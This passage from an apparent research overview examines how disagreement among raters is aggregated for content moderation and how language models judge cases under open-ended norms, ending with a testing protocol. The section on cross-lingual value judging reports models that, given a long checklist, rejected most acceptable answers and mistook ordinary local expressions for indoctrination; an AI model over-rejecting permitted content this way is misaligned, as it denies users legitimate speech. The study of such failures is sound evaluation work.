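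The researchers also compared the raters with Perspective API, a widely used tool that scores text for toxicity and similar qualities. For each post, they measured the gap between the tool's "identity attack" score and the share of raters who would report it. For the n-word, the average gap was 0.14 when raters imagined that the author was an outsider and 0.42 when they imagined that the author was Black. The tool receives only the text, and its scores fit the assumption that an outsider wrote it. Guessing each author's identity might narrow the gap, but Chance and colleagues oppose this because it would support surveillance.

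### Predicting how each person would answer

Developers can train a model to predict how raters' judgements are split instead of a single label. If three of five raters call a comment toxic, the model learns to output 60%, which researchers call a soft label. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for this approach wherever disagreement is systematic, because the spread of answers describes people's views better than any one vote does. However, a soft label doesn't show who disagreed. The other two raters could be careless, or they could be the only raters from the group the comment was about.

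Jury learning, the method of Gordon and colleagues, keeps that information:

1. A model learns to predict how each individual rater would score a new comment, using the text, the rater's past scores and the groups the rater belongs to.
2. The operator specifies a jury, for example twelve seats with six for women and six for Black raters.
3. The software fills the seats at random with raters who match, predicts each one's score and takes the mean.
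4. It repeats this with 100 juries and reports the median result.

The predictions missed individual raters' scores by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for the standard model. When the model's only information about the rater was group membership, the error was 0.81. Most of the improvement therefore came from raters' own past answers, which fits what Chance and colleagues found about shared identity.

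To see whether the choice of jury mattered, the researchers asked moderators from Discord, Reddit and Twitch to design juries for an imaginary platform. The share of non-White members in the 16 usable juries was 2.9 times the share among the dataset's raters. On average, these juries reversed 13.6% of the standard model's decisions, mostly on comments that had divided the raters more than usual.

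The jurors are only predictions of real people, who have never seen the post, may have changed their minds since they rated the training data, and cannot talk to one another. An operator could also fill the jury with bigots. Gordon and colleagues want operators to publish the composition of their juries, and they warn that a platform might use a jury to avoid blame for its own decisions.

Later work supports modelling raters individually. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which teams could predict the spread of answers, each rater's own answer, or both, on tasks such as spotting irony. The three best systems predicted each rater's answer and then added up those predictions to get the spread. Every rater in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the contest did not show whether such systems can predict the answers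 of raters they have not seen.

Asking a language model to predict how people would disagree would be cheaper than collecting repeated human ratings. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, using posts that people had labelled for hate speech and emotion, and chatbot answers that people had compared. On the most divisive items, models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers beat their ordinary counterparts in only 18% of comparisons. In a small sample of cases where the two kinds of model differed, the reasoning models usually reasoned as if everyone would apply the guidelines the same way.

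Small models trained on thousands of human ratings often predicted disagreement among human raters better than large ones did. On random hate-speech posts, the correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was 0.55 for the best small model and 0.46 for the best large one, though large models were closer on the most divisive hate-speech posts. The models tested were from early 2025, and newer ones may have improved. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) still describes the match between model and human disagreement as partial. An operator who wants to use predicted disagreement to decide which cases go to people should therefore check the predictions against real raters first.

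### One set of ratings, several decisions

Even with good ratings, a system still has to combine them into a decision, and the result can depend on the method it uses. In a hypothetical example, a platform asks a large panel whether to remove a post in which someone greets a friend with a slur. Group A consists of the people the slur targets.

| Group | Share of raters | Favour removal |
|---|---|---|
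| A | 20% | 25% |
| B | 50% | 70% |
| C | 30% | 45% |

Four ways of combining these answers give three different results:

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 0.2 × 25 + 0.5 × 70 + 0.3 × 45 = 53.5% | Remove |
| Equal weight per group | (25 + 70 + 45) / 3 = 46.7% | Keep |
| Jury from the affected group | 25% | Keep |
| Majority required in every group | B favours removal, A and C oppose it | No decision |

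The formal case for simple majority is strong. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with two options, it is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets a single changed vote break a tie. But the result depends on who happens to be on the panel. If the platform had recruited 30% of its raters from group A and 40% from group B, support for removal would have been 49%, and the post would have stayed up.

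Giving each group equal weight removes that accident. It also makes one vote from group A count 2.5 times as much as one from group B, which needs a justification, such as a history of harm. The result also depends on how the platform defines the groups. If it merged A and C, 37% of the new group would favour removal. Averaging that with group B's 70% gives 53.5%, so the platform would remove the post even though nobody had changed their vote.

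A jury from the affected group relies on the people who know the word best and have most to lose from abuse. Twelve jurors drawn at random from group A would reach a majority for removal only about once in 70 draws. Twelve drawn from the whole panel would vote to remove 48% of the time, keep 30% of the time and tie otherwise, so the result from a single mixed jury would depend largely on luck. That is a good reason for Gordon and colleagues to sample a hundred juries. Deciding who counts as affected is harder. Offended strangers have a stake too, and ordinary courts exclude jurors with a personal stake in a case.

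### Agreement across groups

Bridging means requiring agreement between people who usually disagree. Its best-known use is Community Notes on X, where users write short corrections to misleading posts and other users rate the corrections. Meta has adopted a similar system. Notes add context to posts but do not remove them, so they are an imperfect guide to moderation, but X publishes its Community Notes data and researchers have studied the notes closely.

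X does not ask raters which side they are on. It infers this from their past ratings, with a model that predicts the rating *r* that user *u* will give to note *n*:

*r*(*u*, *n*) = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here *μ* is a general average and *i*ᵤ is how generous the user is. The terms *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ place the user and the note on a line of viewpoints, so their product is positive when both are on the same side. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the note's appeal regardless of viewpoint, and the basic rule requires it to be at least 0.40.

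In an invented example, *μ* is 0.4 and two raters, both with *i*ᵤ = 0, sit at +1 and −1 on the line. A partisan note with *i*ₙ = 0.1 and *f*ₙ = 0.4 has a predicted rating of 0.9 from the rater on its own side and 0.1 from the other. A broader note with *i*ₙ = 0.4 and *f*ₙ = 0.1 has predicted ratings of 0.9 and 0.7. If nine in ten raters come from the partisan note's side, that note averages 0.82 and looks popular, but only the broader note passes.

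X switched to this system from a form of majority rule in February 2022. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compares the months before and after. Contributors became less clearly divided into two camps, although the share of negative interactions between them rose from 0.32 to 0.39. The new rule settled the status of fewer notes. Ten outside evaluators gave a sample of notes from the later period a higher average score (28.8 against 15.5), but the difference was not statistically significant. Other things on the platform also changed during those months, so the comparison cannot prove that the rule caused any of these differences.

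Bridging leaves most notes unpublished, including some accurate ones. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, analysed 212.9 million ratings and report a publication rate of 10.85%. Many of the unpublished notes may be bad, but *Community Notes* (2025), a study of participation across languages, cites a Center for Countering Digital Hate report in which 74% of accurate notes about election misinformation never received enough agreement to appear.

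Bridging also depends on which divide the system looks for. X's model looks for one, roughly between left and right. Andreou and Sirivianos found a second, largely separate divide that they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely split raters politically, X had published 71.5% of those that were also neutral on the second divide, but only 11.7% of those furthest from neutral on it. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful. Still, a model with only one divide records them as weakly polarised and unappealing, and doesn't record that people at one end of the second divide liked them.

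How a platform defines the sides matters for slurs, because the divide between the people a word targets and everyone else may not follow party lines. A decision that pleases outsiders on the left and the right could count as having support from both sides while most of the targeted group rejects it. If the platform instead treats that group as one of the sides, the group gains a veto, but so does every other side, including one that dislikes the group.

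In the invented example, neither removing the post nor keeping it has a majority in all three groups. The post then stays up by default, so the rule favours keeping it even though nobody decided to keep it. With the same votes, a platform that hid posts until it reached a decision would leave the post hidden.

### Discussion before the vote

All these methods take people's first answers as fixed. Deliberation lets people hear one another's reasons and change their minds before they vote. *Beyond Community Notes* (2025) mentions juries of real users as one alternative way of choosing notes, instead of bridging.

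Discussion is most useful when people disagree because some have missed something. One post that Chance and colleagues studied paraphrased a song by the rapper Noname, and a reader who did not recognise the lyrics could easily misjudge it. Suppose the greeting in the invented example was also a song lyric, and that learning this reduced group B's support for removal from 70% to 48%. All three groups would then favour keeping the post, and even the strict bridging rule would produce a decision.

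Annotators of training data can use a method that takes less effort than a meeting. For one dataset in the 2025 contest, four annotators labelled 500 items and explained each label, then judged whether each label and explanation made sense. This can separate mistakes from real differences.

Discussion can also make judgements worse, because like-minded groups sometimes talk themselves into more extreme positions and confident speakers can dominate. It is also slow, so a platform could use it to settle a policy on reclaimed slurs but not to decide each post the policy covers.

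### From public constitutions to pluralistic models

The best-known attempt to put public judgements into a language model was Collective Constitutional AI. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online tool that groups people by how they vote. The organisers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution and trained a model on it. This model was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's own constitution, and showed less bias than that model on a standard test of social stereotypes.

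The organisers chose statements using a softer form of bridging, which multiplies together each group's level of agreement. In the invented example, removal would score 0.25 × 0.70 × 0.45 = 0.08 and keeping would score 0.75 × 0.30 × 0.55 = 0.12. Keeping would therefore win, although most of group B opposes it.

The vote worked better for shared values than for contested ones. The final list excluded statements that split the opinion groups, including rival statements about whether the common good or individual liberty should come first. A chatbot can do without a rule on that question, but an adjudicator may have to decide a case that depends on the answer.

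In 2024 the computer scientist Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three kinds of pluralistic model in their *Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*:

- An **Overton pluralistic** model presents the whole range of reasonable answers.
- A **steerable** model can adopt a particular perspective on request.
- A **distributionally pluralistic** model gives each answer as often as a given population would.

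These models suit different jobs in adjudication. An Overton model could summarize the arguments about "my cholo" for a human moderator. A steerable model could apply the view of a community the platform had chosen. A distributional model could estimate how users would split, but it would be a poor judge because, in the invented example, it would remove about 53 or 54 of every 100 identical posts and keep the others.

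Later researchers built parts of this. Some attached small models of particular communities to a larger general one, and Sorensen and Yejin Choi's system won the 2025 contest on predicting disagreement. Ordinary chatbots have changed less. Bao and colleagues wrote 91 prompts that involved conflicting aims, legitimate disagreement or missing information, and gave them to four models. The models recognised the difficulty and handled it properly in only 13.7% of their answers. The prompts were few and synthetic, and Bao and colleagues offer them to demonstrate what ordinary tests miss, not to measure how often models fail in use.

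### Weighing moral theories

Aggregation can also combine moral views instead of people. Someone who is unsure which moral theory is right can give each theory a credence, meaning a probability of being correct, and choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness:

*EC*(*a*) = Σ *C*(*Tᵢ*) × *CWᵢ*(*a*)

*C*(*Tᵢ*) is the credence in theory *Tᵢ*, and *CWᵢ*(*a*) is how good option *a* is according to that theory. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) gives a more general version that also sums over possible facts, such as whether the writer and recipient are friends.

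In the earlier example of the invented post, keeping the post is worth 0. The adjudicator has 60% credence in a view on which removal is worth +1, because it spares other readers an insult, and 40% credence in a view on which removal is worth −5, because it silences people who have reclaimed a word used to abuse them. The expected value of removal is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−5) = −1.4, so the post stays up even though the more likely view favours removing it. Removal would have the higher expected value only if the adjudicator's credence in the first view were above five-sixths.

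This resembles taking an umbrella when rain is unlikely but would ruin your suit. However, one person can value staying dry and ruining a suit on a single scale, whereas the +1 and the −5 come from different theories. Each theory can rank the options, and perhaps compare the sizes of the differences between them, but neither provides a way to convert its values into the other's. Dividing all the second theory's values by five would leave its recommendations unchanged, but the expected value of removal would become 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, so the post would be removed.

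The philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend this general approach in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). They propose rescaling theories that lack a common unit so that each has the same variance across the options. With only two theories and two options, this makes the stakes equal, so the more probable theory always wins. The claim that the second view has more at stake, which decided the case above, then has no effect. Other philosophers think comparing stakes across theories is meaningless and would follow the theory they find most probable.

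Weighting moral theories by credence has further problems. Some theories only rank or forbid options, so they provide no numbers to weight. A theory with 1% credence can control every decision if it assigns enormous stakes. A value pluralist might reject the method altogether, because it treats free expression and protection from insult as rival guesses about what is valuable, whereas pluralists think both are valuable. It would also be a mistake to use survey results as credences, because a view held by 40% of people is not necessarily 40% likely to be true.

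### Whether a vote can replace moral reasoning

Baum and Slavkovik argue that leaving moral theory aside and letting the public decide does not avoid these difficulties. They distinguish moral aggregation, which weighs the considerations in a case, from social aggregation, which combines people's judgements. They claim that social aggregation only moves the moral choices elsewhere, often to where they are harder to see.

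Their example is the 1972 photograph of Phan Thi Kim Phúc, a naked child fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. Leaving it up has two considerations in its favour, its public-domain status and its historical importance, and one against, the child's dignity. Removing it has one in favour and one against. The photograph stays if the software counts favourable points, but neither option is acceptable if any serious objection is a veto. A platform that polls its users instead must still decide who gets a vote, what to ask them and how to combine the answers. Each of these decisions favours somebody, and each can change the result, as the invented example shows.

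No neutral procedure can end the argument. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, no method of combining everyone's rankings into a collective ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. One is that if everybody prefers one option to another, so does the group. Another is that the group's choice between two options should not depend on how people rank a third. Any method that meets both lets one person dictate the result.

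Majority voting runs into trouble as soon as a platform can also limit a post's reach. Suppose that three equally large groups rank the options like this:

| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-speech supporters | Keep | Limit | Remove |
| Opponents of half-measures | Remove | Keep | Limit |
| Cautious users | Limit | Remove | Keep |

Two of the three groups would rather keep the content than limit it, two would rather limit it than remove it, and two would rather remove it than keep it. Whichever option the platform picks, a majority prefers another.

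A platform can avoid some of these votes by letting each user decide what to see. The economist Amartya Sen argued that individuals should decide certain matters for themselves, whatever the majority wants, and Baum and Slavkovik apply this to a phone that filters nudity for an owner who objects to it. Personal filters work less well for slurs. Chance and colleagues cite a user study in which a participant objected to an "n-word" switch because it would also hide Black users' reclaimed uses of the word. A personal filter also doesn't change what everybody else reads.

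Defenders of democratic methods can accept most of this argument. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued in 2024 that voting theory should guide how developers combine human feedback, and much of that theory concerns what each voting rule does. Defenders can add that moral aggregation has a worse version of the same problem. Somebody has to choose the moral theories, the credence given to each and the exchange rate between them, and if that person works for the platform, the users have had no say. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron defended majority decision on similar grounds in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). He thought that when people disagree about justice, counting each view equally respects them as people capable of judging. Appealing to the correct answer cannot do this, because the correct answer is what they disagree about.

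This is a good reply to anyone who wants experts to calculate the answer. It is a weaker reply to Baum and Slavkovik, who want the assumptions behind voting to be explicit and open to challenge but do not reject voting itself. Voting also needs a minimum set of rights that no majority can override, and moral argument has to justify those rights.

Both sides have reason to object if a platform chooses how to combine ratings after the ratings arrive. With the invented panel, an operator who wanted the post removed could choose a simple majority, and one who wanted it kept could choose equal weights or an affected-group jury. Either could truthfully say that the users had decided. Publishing the groups, the weights and the default before collecting any ratings would make it much harder to pick a method for the result it gives.

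## Testing how language models judge when the norm leaves room

After an organisation has chosen its norms and a way to combine judgements about them, it still has to find out how its model decides real cases. It cannot simply count errors on a standard such as "unfit for work", so researchers instead give the model cases that human judges have already decided, or change one detail of a case and see whether the decision changes. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and the researcher Shivam Saran have combined these methods in two experiments.

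### A war-crimes appeal

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) reused a 2016 experiment by the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, who asked 31 US federal judges to decide an appeal closely based on a real case at the war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a senior officer of aiding atrocities by supplying the forces that committed them. The question on appeal was whether the prosecution also had to prove that he "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes.

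Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant. Some judges received an earlier decision that did not require specific direction, which supported the conviction, and the others received one that did, which supported reversal. The defendant was either a remorseful man who later worked for reconciliation or an unrepentant one who had publicly ridiculed the tribunal. The precedent was legally relevant but not binding, whereas the defendant's later attitude was supposed to be irrelevant. They later gave the same case to 91 law students.

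Posner and Saran had GPT-4o decide each of the four versions 25 times. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the between-group differences reported in the paper.

| Precedent supports | Defendant | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Sympathetic | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Conviction | Unsympathetic | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Reversal | Sympathetic | 80% | 83% | 60% |
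| Reversal | Unsympathetic | 72% | 88% | 61% |

The precedent affected GPT-4o's decisions, while the defendant's character made no statistically significant difference. The judges did roughly the opposite, and the students resembled GPT-4o. But with 31 judges spread over four versions, each percentage for the judges comes from about ten people or fewer. GPT-4o also tended to follow precedent but didn't always do so. It upheld about three in four convictions when the precedent favoured overturning them, perhaps because it had learned from its training data that appeal courts usually affirm.

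No judge, student or run of GPT-4o cited sympathy as a reason, and the judges' short opinions look as legalistic as anyone else's, so reading the judges' explanations could not have revealed the effect of sympathy. Spamann and Klöhn could detect it only because they changed the defendant and kept the law the same.

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. When they told it to take sympathy into account, it typically mentioned the defendant's good works but dismissed them, and it stopped responding to the precedent. When they told it to reason as a legal realist, who accepts that judges may depart from formal law to avoid bad results, it still upheld the conviction every time and gave policy reasons. The defendant's character affected its answers only when they asked it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar.

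Posner and Saran also repeated the experiment 14 times with other models or other settings for temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. In 12 of these repetitions, the model's decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'. GPT-4.1 was the exception. Gemini 3 Pro followed precedent and showed no effect of sympathy, but Llama 4 Scout favoured the sympathetic defendant, and Gemini 2.5 Pro convicted him more often at one of its two settings. Posner and Saran suspect that GPT-4o missed the cues because it received only summaries of the longest documents. But they report that the cues were in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full, so real differences between the models seem at least as likely.

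### A car accident between two states

Because a war-crimes appeal is far from a judge's normal work, Posner and Saran (2026) chose a more ordinary dispute for *Silicon Formalism*, one that Daniel Klerman and Spamann had put to 61 US federal judges in a 2024 study. A woman suffered severe injuries in a car her friend was driving, and a court valued her pain and other non-economic losses at 750,000 dollars. Nebraska law would give her the full sum, but Kansas law then capped it at 250,000. The accident happened in one of these states, and both friends lived in the other.

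The judge had to choose between the two laws, and Klerman and Spamann varied three things:

- **The court.** Wyoming applies the law of the place where the accident happened, which is a rule. South Dakota applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which is a standard.
- **The location.** The accident happened in Kansas and the friends lived in Nebraska, or the reverse.
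- **The sympathetic party.** Either the injured woman or the driver had the more appealing life story.

This 2×2×2 design has eight versions, and GPT-5 decided each of them 25 times.

| Decisions that followed the law | Wyoming (rule) | South Dakota (standard) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 10 of 13 (77%) | 22 of 48 (46%) | 32 of 61 (52%) |
| GPT-5 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 200 of 200 |

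Sympathy had no significant effect on either group. The judges followed the rule more often than the standard, but with only 13 judges in Wyoming, the difference was not statistically significant.

These figures depend on what counts as an error. Klerman and Spamann counted any decision that didn't apply the law their design treated as correct. In Wyoming, that was the law of the place of the accident, and in South Dakota, it was the law of the shared home state. Posner and Saran kept this definition to compare the results, but they doubt that it suits South Dakota. The legal text behind the standard lists several connections to weigh, including where the injury and the conduct occurred, and says only that the shared home state is "likely" to matter most. One judge chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment were all there. If the standard allows that, he didn't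 make an error, and GPT-5's perfect score in South Dakota means that it always adopted the usual reading. The comparison of errors would then depend on the 13 judges in Wyoming.

The design also cannot separate the effect of the law's form from the effect of its content. Wyoming has a rule that points to the place of the accident, while South Dakota has a standard that points to the shared home state. Judges may have complied more in Wyoming because rules constrain them, or because the place of the accident seems to them the natural choice. GPT-4.1 always chose the shared home state, so it scored 100% in South Dakota and 0% in Wyoming. The South Dakota cases alone could not distinguish it from a model that had weighed the standard carefully. A cleaner experiment would add a state with a strict home-state rule.

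Among the other models, Gemini 3 Pro followed the law in every case, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 92%, GPT-4o in 90%, o4-mini in 79%, Llama 4 Maverick in 75% and Llama 4 Scout in 50%. The most advanced models tested therefore showed none of the variation found among the judges, though laboratories have since released newer models.

### Mistakes or justice

Many of the judges' departures favoured the injured woman. By the experiment's definition of the law, 46% of the judges should have applied the Kansas cap, but only 31% did. The shortfall was 17 percentage points in South Dakota and 8 in Wyoming. Posner and Saran suggest that the other judges thought it unjust to compensate a badly injured person for only a third of her losses, and that the looser standard made it easier to justify avoiding the cap. Both of the Wyoming judges who avoided it invoked an exception for public policy, and 14 state supreme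 courts have struck down similar caps.

There is also good evidence that some departures were plain mistakes. In 14 of the 26 South Dakota departures, the judge looked at where the friends lived at the time of the trial, but the legal test is where they lived at the time of the accident. In nine of the 26, the judge imposed the cap when the expected answer was not to. Of the 17 South Dakota judges who wrongly avoided the cap, none mentioned it in their reasons. A judge who dislikes the cap may be less careful about a date that leads to it, so dislike and error can both explain the same decision.

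In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran argue that GPT-4o was probably the worse judge, because it decided like students and few people think that students judge better than professionals. This inference is weak because students could be better than professionals at applying a precedent but worse at most other parts of the job.

Posner and Saran also discuss a 2018 study of bail in New York, where the law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would flee. The study estimated that using a predictive model could cut jailing by 41.9% without any increase in crime, partly because judges were also weighing the seriousness of the offence. A formalist, who wants judges to apply the law as written, would say the judges were disobeying the statute, while a realist would say they were correcting its failure to consider public safety. A Washington Post column, quoted in the University of Chicago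 Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, drew the same contrast between the judges' "manifest fallibility" and "their superior wisdom".

An agency has to decide whether it wants some flexibility for harsh cases before it can treat a score of 100% as good. If it does, it could write an exception into the norm, like Wyoming's public-policy exception. A higher court can review a judge's decision to apply an exception, but it has nothing to review if the judge avoids the cap without mentioning it.

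### The same question twice

GPT-5 gave the same answer in all 25 runs of each version, but other models have been much less consistent on harder questions. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) collected 500 US federal appeals in which one judge had dissented. They used a model to summarize each case in five paragraphs, changing the names and including the best arguments for each side. They then asked each of three models 20 times who should win each case, at temperature 0, which should make the output as repeatable as possible.

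A model counted as unstable on a question if even one of its 20 answers differed from the rest. Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. OpenAI's o1, whose temperature users could not lower, was unstable on 14 of the 50 questions it received. In many of the unstable cases for GPT-4o and Gemini, only one or two of the 20 answers differed. But if a model favours one side in 14 runs out of 20, two people with identical cases have a 42% chance of opposite results (2 × 0.7 × 0.3).

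A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers in each pair differed because they gave the arguments different weight. In one free-speech case, the law allowed a restriction on advertising only if it was no broader than necessary, and the models sometimes found that the restriction met this test and sometimes that it didn't. This problem differs from the disagreement between models over vague principles because the contradictory answers come from the same model.

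GPT-5 may have been more consistent because it is a better model or because its question was easier. It was newer than the models that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested, but the accident case was also designed to have a correct answer, while real judges had split on all 500 appeals. Running current models on those appeals would help separate the two explanations.

Stable answers can still depend on how someone asks. In *Simulating AI Constitutional Interpretation* (2024), Coan and Surden describe an experiment with ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on the questions behind two US Supreme Court decisions, one on abortion and one on race in university admissions. In *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation* (2025), they conclude that models' answers to constitutional questions are highly sensitive to prompt wording and counterarguments. Posner and Saran did not find this with GPT-5,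 but they tried only a few variations. GPT-5 still followed the law every time when they told it that it was in an experiment.

A judge should be open to the parties' arguments, since a hearing is otherwise pointless, but should not side with the better advocate regardless of the merits. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, designed a test of how language models respond to advocacy. They took 15 split decisions from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, and had stronger and weaker models write the arguments for each side. A judging model then decided the same case with different pairs of advocates and with the arguments in a different order. If its decision depends on the advocate when the facts and law stay the same, a party who can afford better drafting has an advantage.

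### Judging values in fourteen languages

All these experiments were in English and mostly used American law. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can judge the values in 4,750 answers, in 14 languages, to questions about public issues. Native speakers first decided whether each issue was a matter of consensus or pluralism in its setting. An acceptable answer had to follow the shared norm on a consensus issue, while on a pluralist issue it had to respect local sensitivities and include the main perspectives without promoting one of them. An answer that failed any of seven checks counted as inappropriate.

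The ten leading models in the study, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged between 69% and 76% of the answers correctly when given only a short definition of the task. About 65% of the answers were inappropriate, so a model that rejected every answer would have scored about 65%, not far below that range. With the full list of checks, the models reached 74% to 83%.

The checks also reversed the direction of the errors in several models. With only the definition, GPT-5.2 accepted 92% of the appropriate answers and caught 58% of the inappropriate ones. With the checks, it caught 95% of the inappropriate answers but accepted 37% of the appropriate ones. Qwen 3.5 Plus kept a better balance, with 88% and 78%. The number of checks explains part of the increase in wrongly rejected answers. If each of seven checks wrongly fails an acceptable answer 5% of the time, independently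 of the others, about 30% of acceptable answers will fail at least one. A platform that gives its model a long list of grounds for removal can expect a similar effect.

Accuracy also varied by language. With the short definition, GPT-5.2 was right on 83% of the Spanish items and 57% of the Chinese ones. With the checks, GPT-5.4 scored 83% in Arabic and 70% in Urdu. But Chen and colleagues collected different questions for each language, so some languages may have had harder ones. Models similar to those tested also helped select the items and recheck the labels, which could favour models that make the same mistakes.

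Chen and colleagues found that in the weakest combinations of language and topic, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 tended to mistake ordinary local expressions for indoctrination. A moderation system that made this kind of error would remove harmless posts.

### What a community values

A country or a language is still a crude unit, since two groups in the same city can have different norms. In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can recognise what particular online communities value. They took 75,000 comments from 15 communities on Reddit, a discussion site where users vote on comments. Half came from the top 5% of their community by score, and half from the bottom 70%.

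The main measure was AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen valued comment above a randomly chosen less valued one. Guessing gives 0.5. Among prompted models, GPT-4o did best, scoring 0.62 when given a description of the community and the comment being replied to. Small language models trained on past comments reached 0.71 with the same context. A different kind of small model, trained separately for each community, averaged 0.74. Ranking comments by how inoffensive they were gave 0.45, worse than guessing.

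With simple prompts, the large models also missed more than 80% of the comments that communities valued. They tended to reject short jokes, swearing and references that only insiders would understand. On a forum for historians, they instead approved of comments that sounded authoritative but were wrong.

The prompting method may account for part of the 80%. The prompt asked whether a comment was in the top 5%, although half the test comments were, so a model that applied that threshold literally would answer "no" most of the time. The prompted models also gave only yes-or-no answers, which makes it harder to score well on a ranking measure. The small language models also gave yes-or-no answers and still did better, so the advantage of local training seems real.

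The comments date from 2016 and 2017, and votes partly reflect timing and visibility. A community may also upvote something that the platform has good reason to forbid, so a popular comment isn't necessarily permissible. Still, a model that treats swearing as a sign of low worth would probably misread "my cholo" too. The results suggest that a one-paragraph description of Ecuadorian usage would help it less than a few thousand local examples.

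### Norms a model knows and norms it is told

A model may misjudge a local custom because it lacks information about the custom or because it fails to use information it has. Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, separated these possibilities with 9,261 scenarios from 75 countries, built from published country profiles. In one, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present. According to the profile, the host should set it aside to open later. The researchers asked three open models for advice and varied the information in the prompt. The table shows how often the advice matched the documented norm.

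| Information in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the situation | 44% | 40% | 52% |
| The country | 58% | 63% | 75% |
| The country and the true norm | 93% | 93% | 96% |
| The country and a false norm | 18% | 16% | 43% |

The models' advice fitted English-speaking countries better than others by 22 to 26 percentage points when the prompt named no country. Naming the country reduced this gap to 7 to 9 points. The models also did much better when choosing between two options than when writing freely. Gemma, for example, picked the right option 84% of the time when the prompt named the country. Multiple-choice tests can therefore overstate how well a model will perform in use.

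The false norm reduced correct advice the most. To find out why, Arif and colleagues blocked the connections that carry information from the false sentence to the rest of the model. Llama's rate of correct advice rose from 18% to 58% and Gemma's from 14% to 67%, about the same as with no stated norm. The models had therefore retained the correct information about the country, but the false sentence had overridden it. Further training on examples with false norms raised the rate to between 85% and 93%, but slightly reduced compliance with true norms.

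These are fairly small models, and larger ones may resist better. A country profile is also a generalisation that many residents would dispute. The finding still matters for adjudication because parties routinely make claims about custom. Someone who wants a comment removed could write that everyone in Ecuador takes "cholo" as an insult, and a model might accept it. Training the model to distrust such claims could also lead it to disregard the platform's policy when that policy departs from local custom. The model would need to treat the policy as an instruction and the party's claim as evidence.

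### A test protocol

An organisation can adapt these methods to its own model and cases. Before each test below, it should write down whether the decision ought to change.

1. **Repeat the run.** Submit the identical case at least 20 times. If the decisions vary, the outcome depends partly on chance. Fewer runs can easily miss this: if a model gives the less common answer one time in ten, five runs will all agree 59% of the time, and 20 runs will do so 12% of the time.
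2. **Reword the question.** Keep the facts and the norm, but change the phrasing, the order of the arguments or the skill with which each side puts them. If the decision changes, whoever drafts the text has an influence that the merits don't justify.
3. **Translate it.** Have a bilingual reader confirm that the meaning has survived. A changed decision then shows that people receive different treatment because of their language. A slur should stay in the original, because its translation may not be a slur.
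4. **Swap legally irrelevant facts.** Change a name, a job or a show of remorse. A changed decision reveals a bias that the written reasons may hide. Somebody has to decide which facts are irrelevant, and that can itself be contested: remorse might say something about what a war-crimes defendant had intended.
5. **Change the jurisdiction.** The decision should change where the applicable norms require a different result, and stay the same where they don't. A model that never changes is probably applying a default of its own. One that changes without a legal reason is reacting to the place, as some models did in the July 2026 study of refusals.

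Suppose an agency tests a model on the warehouse worker's disability claim. She can stand for three hours, and the law leaves open whether that makes her unfit for work. The results in this table are invented.

| Version of the claim | Granted, out of 20 | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 | Chance affects the outcome |
| "Cannot stand for more than three hours" becomes "can stand for up to three hours" | 6 | The wording affects the outcome |
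| Spanish translation | 14 | No sign of a problem |
| She was rude to the official | 15 | No sign of a problem |
| A country whose law treats anyone who cannot stand for four hours as unfit | 15 | The model is not applying that country's rule |

If the model grants the original claim 75% of the time, the number of grants will typically vary by about two from one set of 20 runs to the next. The difference between 15 and 14 is within that variation, but the fall to 6 is hard to explain by chance. In the last row, every claim should succeed. The agency would need to test many claims in this way because any single claim may be unusual.

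A model that granted every claim would pass all five rows, much as GPT-4.1 looked perfect in South Dakota. The agency should therefore add a country whose law clearly requires a refusal. It should also rerun the whole set whenever it changes models, because most of the instability that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found was specific to one model. A new model may give inconsistent answers on a claim that the old one decided consistently.

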